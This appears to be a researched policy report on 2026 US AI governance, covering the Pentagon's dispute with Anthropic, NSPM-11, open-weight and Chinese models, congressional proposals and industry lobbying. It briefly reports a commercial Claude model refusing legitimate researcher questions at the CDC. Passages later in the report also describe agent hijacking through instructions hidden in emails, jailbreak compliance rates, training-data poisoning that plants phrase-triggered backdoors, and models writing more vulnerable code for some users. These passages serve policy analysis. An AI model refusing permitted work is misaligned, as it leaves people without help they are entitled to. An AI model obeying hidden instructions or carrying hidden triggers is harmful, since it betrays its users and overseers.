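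The California court had strong evidence that Anthropic's speech influenced the designation. The Pentagon's risk assessment was a four-page memorandum written after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael wrote it, although the department's rules gave the job to the under secretary for intelligence, and he complained in it about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

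The courts also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. Steptoe says the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. According to the California ruling, which describes what appear to be the same incidents, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The ruling also states that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

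In March the government warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged new version. That is possible in principle, since the Pentagon's tests of each new model cannot cover every situation. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the argument applies equally to OpenAI.

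The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other agencies remain free to buy it. A company that writes radar software for the Pentagon and booking software for airlines should still be able to use Claude for the airlines. But Steptoe notes that the Pentagon has suggested banning Claude from some systems even for unrelated work, which may exceed its authority. By mid-October, the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban widely.

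Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a prediction. The request still appears to be pending.

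### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to use their AI on its classified networks. Hegseth's January policy required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so these companies presumably accepted it.

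OpenAI seems to have relied partly on technical safeguards. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with his own company, so his opinion is weak evidence. A technical safeguard could work better than a usage policy because it can block requests that a policy can only forbid. But it enforces the developer's limits only if the Pentagon cannot turn it off.

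### What Memorandum 11 requires

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which set rules for AI throughout the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It gave these agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. It also lets them adapt open-source models or build their own. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

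The main rule for suppliers is that no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that national security staff depend on, or block its use. Companies also may not make significant changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must enforce these requirements through contracts or other means. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the main rule as a ban on "kill switches".

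Claude Gov already seems to meet the technical part of this rule, because Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed copy. It is less clear whether a usage policy counts as a way to block use. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", but Breaking Defense reads it as aimed at any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. It may also be unclear whether a model trained to refuse certain requests breaks the rule.

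Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including those where the company is only a subcontractor. When national security requires it, agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time, but they must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense notes that such an exception would fit the NSA's use of Mythos. The exceptions help agencies avoid suddenly losing an important tool, but they also show that having the best available model gives a company significant bargaining power.

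Buying from several companies reduces the power any one supplier has over a government agency. If one supplier withdraws or demands unwelcome terms, the agency can switch to another. This works less well if only one company has the capability the agency needs, or if every supplier has similar terms.

### Running open weights instead

An agency can avoid much of this bargaining by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own isolated network. No supplier can then switch the model off or read the prompts. Claude Gov offered some of the same protection because Anthropic had no access to deployed copies. The two options therefore differ more in their terms of use and in who maintains the model.

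| | Closed model through an API | Closed model on government or contractor systems | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer switch it off? | Yes | Not in the case of Claude Gov | No |
| Can the developer limit its use? | Yes, by contract and technically | By contract and through training | Through the licence and training, which the agency can undo |
| Who adapts and repairs it? | The developer | The developer supplies new versions | The agency or a contractor |
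| Can the developer withhold the next model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by not publishing it |

Open weights can come with conditions, such as the ban on military use in Meta's Llama licence, so an agency that wants complete freedom has to check the licence first. It also needs its own chips and engineers. If an open model refused legitimate requests, as commercial Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency would have to fine-tune it or pay a contractor to do so, and then test whether the change had damaged the model.

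The agency may also have to accept a weaker model. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was about six months behind comparable closed models. That gap might not matter for summarising documents, but it would for finding flaws in an enemy's networks. Chinese open models are closer to the frontier, but agencies that handle secrets have reason to avoid them, and Congress is considering bans.

Open weights also weaken the protection that a developer's refusal can give the public. If the Pentagon wanted to use AI for mass surveillance, Anthropic's ban would not stop it from using a sufficiently capable open model. Courts, Congress and the department's own rules would have to prevent that use.

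### Could the government compel a developer?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence orders and give them priority over other work. In 2023 President Biden used the act in an order that required developers of very large models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hegseth threatened to go much further by using the act to make Anthropic supply a model on the government's terms.

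The act would probably be most useful for getting a model that a company already sells. The rules for priority orders normally let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that those terms included its usage policy. The government could have replied that a ban on certain military uses was not an ordinary commercial term. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide.

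Removing the usage policy from Claude Gov would have required no technical work, because the Pentagon already had the model and Anthropic could not enforce the policy. Making the company train a new model that did not refuse certain requests would be much harder. It would need the cooperation of skilled employees, who could resign, and officials would struggle to tell whether those employees had done their best. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violated its right to free speech.

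The government has used its other powers mainly to restrict what companies do. The designation kept Anthropic out of defence work, and the June export control directive made it suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither could force the company to supply a model. In February Trump did threaten "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic failed to help during the phase-out, but he did not say which law he would use.

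### Effects on voluntary testing

Developers give the government early access to their models voluntarily, and the dispute could make them less willing to do so. Most of the evidence so far suggests that they still cooperate. While it was suing the Pentagon, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it to partners in April, and it later gave government partners access. OpenAI and Google worked with the government on models in July.

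Coercion may even increase participation, since a company that saw what happened to Anthropic might not want to refuse a government request. But evaluators also need developers to be honest about their models' weaknesses, and the appeals court's ruling gives developers a reason to be careful about what they disclose. The judges used Claude's refusals at one agency, and Anthropic's own account of the restrictions it builds into the model, as evidence of a supply chain risk. A developer that tells evaluators about unpredictable refusals in a new model could give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it.

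The testing framework makes this concern more serious because the NSA, which runs the classified test, is part of the Pentagon. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. In the same case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Both groups were supporting Anthropic, and no developer has publicly refused a test because of the dispute. The effect on testing is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

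The government could reduce the risk by promising not to exclude a supplier because of what it learns in voluntary tests, much as the Treasury has done for banks' scan results. A promise about AI tests would be harder to keep, because the Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a model it plans to buy is unreliable. The Pentagon could instead run separate tests for purchasing, as it already does before deploying each new version of Claude.

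## American support for domestic open models and limits on Chinese ones

An American agency or company that wants to run an open model itself can usually get a better one from China than from the United States. The federal government can respond by helping American developers publish stronger models or by limiting the use of Chinese ones. Since 2025 it has praised the first option but spent little on it, and it has begun to limit Chinese models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

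### Official support since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied open weights for President Biden and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions permanently. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence of the risks, compare it with specified thresholds and change policy if the risks became significant enough. It also warned that the government could not yet monitor many of those risks or respond to them effectively. CAISI would be well suited to that work, but its budget is small and it no longer publishes its research.

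The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open release. It proposed a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics could buy capacity without long contracts with a cloud company. It also backed the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, data and models, and told the NTIA to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. These measures help people who use or study open models, but they do not pay anyone to build one that could compete with Kimi or Qwen.

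The clearest grant came a few weeks later, when the National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to help the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, build fully open models for scientific research. The total, $152 million, is about what the four largest American technology companies spent on AI every four hours that year. The administration's technology strategy of August 2026 does not mention open weights. Companies have themselves paid for the strongest American open models, such as Muse Spark Open and Ergo.

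### What the House committees found

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, opened an investigation in April 2026 into why American companies were adopting Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their joint report on 20 November. The committees had questioned three companies, held classified briefings and consulted American developers.

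Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. It told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility", Uren reports. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These cases are good evidence of why companies choose Chinese models, but they can't show how common the choice is, because the committees wrote to Airbnb after it had publicly praised Qwen and to Anysphere after reports about Composer 2.

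The report finds that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the economy and that much of that use is hard to track. In their first letter to Anysphere, the chairmen wrote that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The Manhattan Institute gives nearly identical numbers, 1.2% and a peak of nearly 30%, but for a much narrower measure, the share of tokens on OpenRouter that Chinese open-weight models handled. If the letter relied on the same data, the chairmen presented one marketplace's figures as global ones.

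OpenRouter's figures exclude direct sales by OpenAI and Anthropic, but the committees warn that spending data from such services could also "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because they exclude companies that run the weights on their own servers. Downloads suggest a smaller Chinese lead. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%.

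According to the report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access through an API. Uren notes that the report does not evaluate the cost of running the weights on private servers. The 30-fold figure is also a maximum, and price per token is an imperfect measure of cost because one model may need several times as many tokens as another to finish the same job. In AISI's cyber tests, a long run with Anthropic's Opus cost less than twice as much as one with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper but also much weaker. A company's savings therefore depend heavily on which Chinese model is good enough for its task.

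The committees attribute part of China's advantage to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, which let developers sustain heavy losses. That support can explain how Moonshot affords to train a model and give it away, but not why an American host can then serve the model cheaply, because the host pays for its own chips and electricity. An American open model of the same size and design would cost that host about the same to run, which is the best argument in the report for building one.

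Among open releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models but only 29% of American ones carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which let people use, alter and sell the work with few conditions. American developers could close that gap by changing their licences, without public money. The Chinese advantage may also be shrinking, since some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

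### How strong is the security evidence?

The report's fifth finding is that the risks of Chinese models are growing and that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations miss. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" because hidden problems are possible in any AI system, and he has a point. According to Yeni Şafak, the report did not establish that the companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American alternatives, acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

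The evidence of ordinary weaknesses is better. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on American ones. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. The agent then follows them as if they came from its owner. A delivery company whose agents read messages from strangers has good reason to worry about this. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same evaluation, so the weakness does not come from publishing weights.

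CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models. The Manhattan Institute suggests that this weakness may be deliberate, but DeepSeek may just have spent less on safety training. The result also matters less for criminal misuse than it seems, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards from either country's open models.

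Companies have also tested Chinese models for flaws in the code they write. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a political subject such as Tibet, even when it was irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. These findings do not prove sabotage, since training a model to avoid political subjects could also make its code worse. But vulnerable code is a problem for an agency whatever the cause, and the agency could run the same test on any model it plans to buy.

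Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. Research by Anthropic and AISI showed that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can give a model a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. A tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to discover the behaviour. This is a reason to keep Chinese models away from power stations and secret networks even without proof of a backdoor, but a much weaker reason to stop Airbnb from using one to answer questions about refunds, provided the system cannot reach customers' payment details.

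The most alarming examples in the report involve attackers using Chinese models, rather than companies using them. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Nothing in the committees' account suggests that the banks used DeepSeek. Even if every American company stopped using Chinese models, the attacker could still run the same model or use a strong American open model for the same purpose.

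The committees compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security again to cut costs. DoorDash is a counterexample because it treats its models' outputs as untrusted, though it said so in response to a congressional inquiry.

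The comparison is right about tracing, because a company can rename and adapt a model in ways it can't adapt a radio mast. It is less convincing about removal. The committees say that replacing a model can take months, and companies regularly switch models anyway as better ones come out. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor could replace them more easily than most companies because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops its own Grok models.

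### What the committees recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations. The table groups their contents by purpose.

| Purpose | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Build American open models | A national initiative with public computing, shared testing, lawful access to frontier models for training, and federal purchases; make trusted American technology easier to get abroad |
| Know which models are running | A standard for recording a model's origin; an AI "bill of materials" listing the models inside a product; systematic testing of Chinese models |
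| Limit Chinese models | Ban them from federal systems and contract work; remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure; stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them |
| Improve defences | Better sharing of threat information; a channel for intelligence on AI threats; incident reporting through CISA; an independent board to investigate serious cases |
| Act against extraction | Tougher measures against unauthorised distillation; scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories |
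| Set lasting rules | Common standards with allies; no excessive regulation of American developers |

The committees do not propose a general ban on Chinese models. In July the chairmen acknowledged that companies use these models for practical reasons, such as cost and avoiding dependence on a few closed suppliers. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The final recommendations largely follow that approach.

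The boldest proposal would let American open developers legally train their models on the answers of Claude or GPT, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service now usually forbid. Uren, who likes the proposal, expects strong objections from the two companies' lobbyists. The government could reduce their objections by paying for the answers. A harder problem is that the resulting model would be public, so Moonshot could download it and learn from it without using fake accounts. That would weaken the committees' own recommended measures against extraction. Washington might still accept this if American companies and allies gained more from the model than Moonshot did.

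None of the proposals is law. Democrats take control of the House in January, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships before they can do much with the proposals. The president could impose some of the limits on agencies and contractors without Congress, as the Department of Homeland Security did with DeepSeek, but Congress would have to appropriate money for a large computing programme.

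### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, has a more modest bill. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* records that he introduced it on 27 August 2026. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee passed it five days later, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

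The bill would make the Commerce Department identify what stops people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. The department would also assess the leading models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, risks to personal data and help with weapons. It would publish the results next to the cost and performance of American alternatives. Evans's summary mentions no grants, computing power or bans.

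Public comparisons would be useful, especially now that CAISI publishes so little. A company choosing a model for customer support could see whether the cheaper one was easier to hijack. But the findings would have to come out quickly, because Moonshot usually replaces its flagship model after about six months.

The bill's definition of a "qualified" open model is likely to be hard to apply to American models built on Chinese ones. American persons must have developed the model and made it available, and the definition excludes models from covered nations or companies those nations control. Ergo presumably qualifies and Kimi does not. But according to the Manhattan Institute, some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese weights. If an American company fine-tunes Qwen and publishes the result, an official could classify it as American because of its last developer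 or Chinese because of its first. The Commerce Department might then promote a model that the House committees want to ban from federal contracts.

After the subcommittee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full committee, the House and the Senate. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends.

### How the tools work on copies and derivatives

Most of these tools affect which model a company chooses next. They differ in how they apply to model files that people have already downloaded and to American models derived from Chinese ones.

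| Tool | Copies already downloaded | American models built on Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing | No direct effect | Makes training from scratch more affordable |
| Grants and prizes | No direct effect | Rules can require recipients to start from scratch |
| Purchase commitments | No direct effect, but give users a reason to switch | Officials must decide whether they qualify |
| Disclosure labels | Reveal known copies; altered ones depend on honest suppliers | Reveal the origin if each builder declares it |
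| Ban in government systems and contracts | Agencies and contractors must remove them | Covered only if the definition includes them |
| General ban | Unlawful to use, but hard to find on private servers | Same, with much more disruption |

#### Computing, grants and purchases

A rough estimate shows that public computing on a useful scale is affordable. By October 2026 the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip does up to 990 trillion operations a second, and might manage 40% of that in practice:

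2 × 10^25 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 14 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, one such run would cost about $35 million. Experiments, failed runs and post-training could easily raise that fivefold, to $175 million. A developer would have to do this twice a year to match Moonshot's pace, so the computing for one competitive family of models might cost $350 million a year, before salaries and data. That is much more than the National Science Foundation's $75 million, but much less than the large companies spend.

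Grants and prizes can cover the other costs. The House report suggests a contest modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paying only for success protects the taxpayer but favours companies that can afford to lose. The organisers would also have to choose the target carefully, because rewarding the best score on a published test would attract developers who train for the test. A start-up might then win most cheaply by fine-tuning Qwen, a Chinese model.

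Investors are reluctant to back open models because revenue is weak, which purchase commitments can help address. If the government promises to spend $200 million on American open models over two years, a developer can plan for that income. But any host can offer an open model, so an agency that buys from the cheapest host may pay nothing to the developer. The government would have to pay the developer for something only it provides, such as maintenance or the next version, or ensure that it receives a share of what the hosts earn. Moonshot and Alibaba have already asked for such a share.

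#### Labels and bans

A bill of materials for AI works like an ingredient list. It can rely partly on cryptographic hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so an agency can check whether a contractor is running a known copy of Kimi K2.5. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the method fails once someone fine-tunes the model. The agency then has to rely on each company in the chain to declare where its model came from.

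Officials would also have to decide how far back to trace a model's origins. Composer 2 is built directly on Chinese weights. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is not, but Nvidia trained it partly on text from Chinese models. Poisoned weights would matter for Composer 2, and bad training text could in principle affect both models. A sensible label would list Chinese weights separately from Chinese model outputs used in training and let the buyer judge. A rule that treated the two alike would probably disqualify a large part of the American open-model industry.

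Bans on contractors' use of Chinese models are easier to enforce than they look, because contractors could lose government income and face penalties for false statements. Cursor's plans suggest that even the threat of a ban can change behaviour. A rule about "the performance of federal contracts" would let contractors use Chinese models for other customers, much as the Pentagon's formal designation did with Claude. But many companies would probably find it easier to stop using Chinese models altogether.

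A general ban on Chinese models would also cover people who sell nothing to the government. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints. For a domestic ban, those would be the companies that host models and the websites that distribute them. The government could make American hosts stop serving Kimi, and most businesses would obey, but it could not easily find copies on private servers.

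The Kaspersky case shows why other software has been easier to ban than open-weight models would be. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already installed there. Antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates, so users had a strong reason to replace it. Downloaded model weights keep working without updates. A general ban on Chinese models would therefore raise costs for law-abiding companies and hardly affect criminals. Such a ban makes little sense while American alternatives are weaker, and it would be less necessary if they were at least as good.

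### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

The Manhattan Institute has proposed a plan that would cost the government very little. American laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them from being sued for cooperating against distillation and other security threats. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claims this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passes an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American models, which they cannot do when a company publishes one without saying when the next will follow.

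Whether the laboratories would agree depends on what counts as capable. Suppose Anthropic had to publish each flagship d months after it went on sale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published it, so an American release could beat it only if d were two or less. Anthropic would then have at most two months to sell each model before every cloud company could offer it at close to cost. No company that depends on API sales would accept that. If d were 12, publishing would hurt Anthropic's business much less, but the published model would be about ten months behind the Chinese one, and few people would want it.

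A laboratory could release a small open model that leads its size class and still keep its flagship well ahead, because the best open model that fits on a single chip is far below the frontier. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss in 2025. Sorting support tickets doesn't require the best model, and Airbnb chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". The release would still compete with its developer's cheaper closed models, but the developer might accept that in return for something valuable.

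The antitrust safe harbour may not be valuable enough to persuade laboratories to release open models. Official antitrust guidance could give them much of what they want without a new law, leaving Congress little to trade. The safe harbour is also worth less to a company that must release open models, since distillers could train on those models' outputs for free. Old or small models are a poor substitute for outputs taken from Fable without permission, so this loss is modest if companies release only those.

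Congress would also worry that laboratories legally allowed to meet about security might discuss how weak a release they could all get away with. The law would have to limit the protection to specific kinds of information, such as the addresses of fake accounts, and exclude release decisions. Somebody would also have to run the evaluations, but CAISI lacks the money, and evaluators chosen by the laboratories would have an interest in pleasing them.

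The hardest case is a model that fails its evaluation because it is dangerously good at hacking. The laboratory must then miss its release date or publish something weaker. A deal that punished missed dates would push companies to publish the dangerous model anyway, but one that always excused them would let a reluctant company avoid every release by failing evaluations. The law could instead require a substitute, such as an older model or a version trained without hacking material, by a fixed later date.

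Meta, Amazon and Nvidia already publish weights and would give up little by signing. OpenAI and Google might accept if their smaller open models counted. Anthropic has alleged the largest-scale distillation by Chinese developers, so it has much to gain from joint defences, but it has never published the weights of a Claude model. Congress could probably persuade it to sign only by accepting small or old models. Those might serve companies like Airbnb well, but Kimi would remain the better choice for a company like Cursor.

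## How companies resist and shape national policy

AI companies try to influence national policy while officials are still writing it, and they seldom all want the same thing. In most of the disputes of 2026, they opposed each other at least as often as they opposed the government. A long government review, for example, delays a closed model but does not affect a company whose open models are exempt. A ban on Chinese models would hurt the American firms that host them and protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheap competition.

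### Forms of resistance

| Method | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount in the third quarter of 2026 | Competitors lobby for the opposite |
| Campaign money | Two networks spent about $117 million on the 2026 elections | Winners need not vote as donors hoped |
| Public letters | About 270 organisations opposed restrictions on open weights | A signature commits a company to nothing |
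| Refusing a voluntary code | Meta and the EU's code of practice | The law behind the code still applies |
| Lawsuits | Anthropic against the Pentagon | Slow, and courts may disagree |
| Relocation | Manus's move from Beijing to Singapore | The first country may still claim control |
| Changing a release | Alibaba kept a flagship's weights private after China proposed export controls | The company gives up users, and its motive is hard to prove |

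Companies use lobbying, donations and letters to try to change a rule, but they can also try to avoid it by moving abroad or releasing a model differently. The American testing framework makes avoidance easy because a developer can escape review by publishing its model's weights, though there is no evidence that any developer has published for that reason.

Nvidia reported $2.15 million in federal lobbying from July to September, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so the comparison is rough. These sums are modest for Washington, where Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

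The lobbying filings list topics but not the positions companies took. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on chip export controls, and their public statements suggest they took opposing sides. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information, which is the main incentive the Manhattan Institute proposes offering labs in exchange for open models.

### How the June order was written

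The White House considered a much stricter policy than the voluntary testing order that President Trump signed on 2 June. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said that future models might be released only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so the comparison implied mandatory approval. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media.

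The mandatory version apparently never reached a finished draft. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes the text that leaked later in May, under which companies could choose to give the government access up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the leaked text's statement that nothing in the testing section authorised mandatory licensing. Some later reports describe the 90 days as a requirement, but the leaked text does not support this.

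Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying in. That morning Trump had taken a call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as his AI and crypto adviser in March. White House staff did not know about the call, and Sacks had earlier indicated that he would not oppose the order.

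The known objections were quite different from one another:

- Sacks feared that voluntary review would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.
- Companies thought 90 days was too long and pushed for 14, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.
- An industry source questioned the Treasury's expertise in software flaws. The same source wondered whether a company could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported.

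Whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped stop the order is less certain. The Washington Post and Axios reported that the two men spoke to Trump before he cancelled the signing, but Musk said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Nobody seems to have disputed Sacks's call.

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models were getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off a framework forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump approved a 30-day window on 1 June, and WIRED's sources said little else of substance had changed.

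Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter window. Its source said that he also kept the framework voluntary and limited it to advanced models, and that he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the language on licensing. But the leaked draft was already voluntary and contained the licensing language, so Sacks may have won those points earlier or defended them against officials who wanted to go further. The cut from 90 days to 30 is the change most clearly traceable to the objections in May. Sacks called it "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying a release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

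The objection to 90 days had some merit, whatever the motives behind it. Closed models then had a lead of about four months over open ones on Epoch AI's index. If Chinese developers had kept to their own schedules, a company that waited 90 days would have lost three months of that lead. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, since developers that train on the outputs of American models would have had to wait as well.

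Sacks also argued that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic was already withholding Mythos. That was true of Mythos, but the argument assumed that every later developer would be as careful. His argument about China was stronger. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that in May he predicted Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, and concluded that the government should strengthen American systems instead of constraining American companies. Only three months later, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. This is a strong argument for repairing software quickly, but early access to American models is one way to find out what needs repair.

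Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to wait too, so a wish to avoid delay doesn't explain how the companies divided. The order would have burdened Anthropic less than it seems, since the company was already keeping its most dangerous model off general sale. A common procedure would also have encouraged its competitors to accept a similar delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that without an order, companies would still face government demands, but through back channels and without stable rules. The suspension of Fable 5 in June suggests that they were right about the demands, although the order was in force by then and did not prevent the suspension.

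### The letter on open weights

Moonshot's Kimi K3 started the next dispute. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Reports that month suggested that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open weights. In a letter published on 24 July, Nvidia and other companies urged Washington not to restrict open models.

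News reports disagree about who signed the 2026 letter urging U.S. support for open-weight AI models, mainly because the list kept growing while the date on the letter stayed the same. The early copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 by the next day, including OpenAI, and Google joined that weekend. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported more than 50 by 28 July. A later copy on Microsoft's website lists about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic never signed.

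The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It accepts that nobody can recall published weights, but says defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also asks officials to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction.

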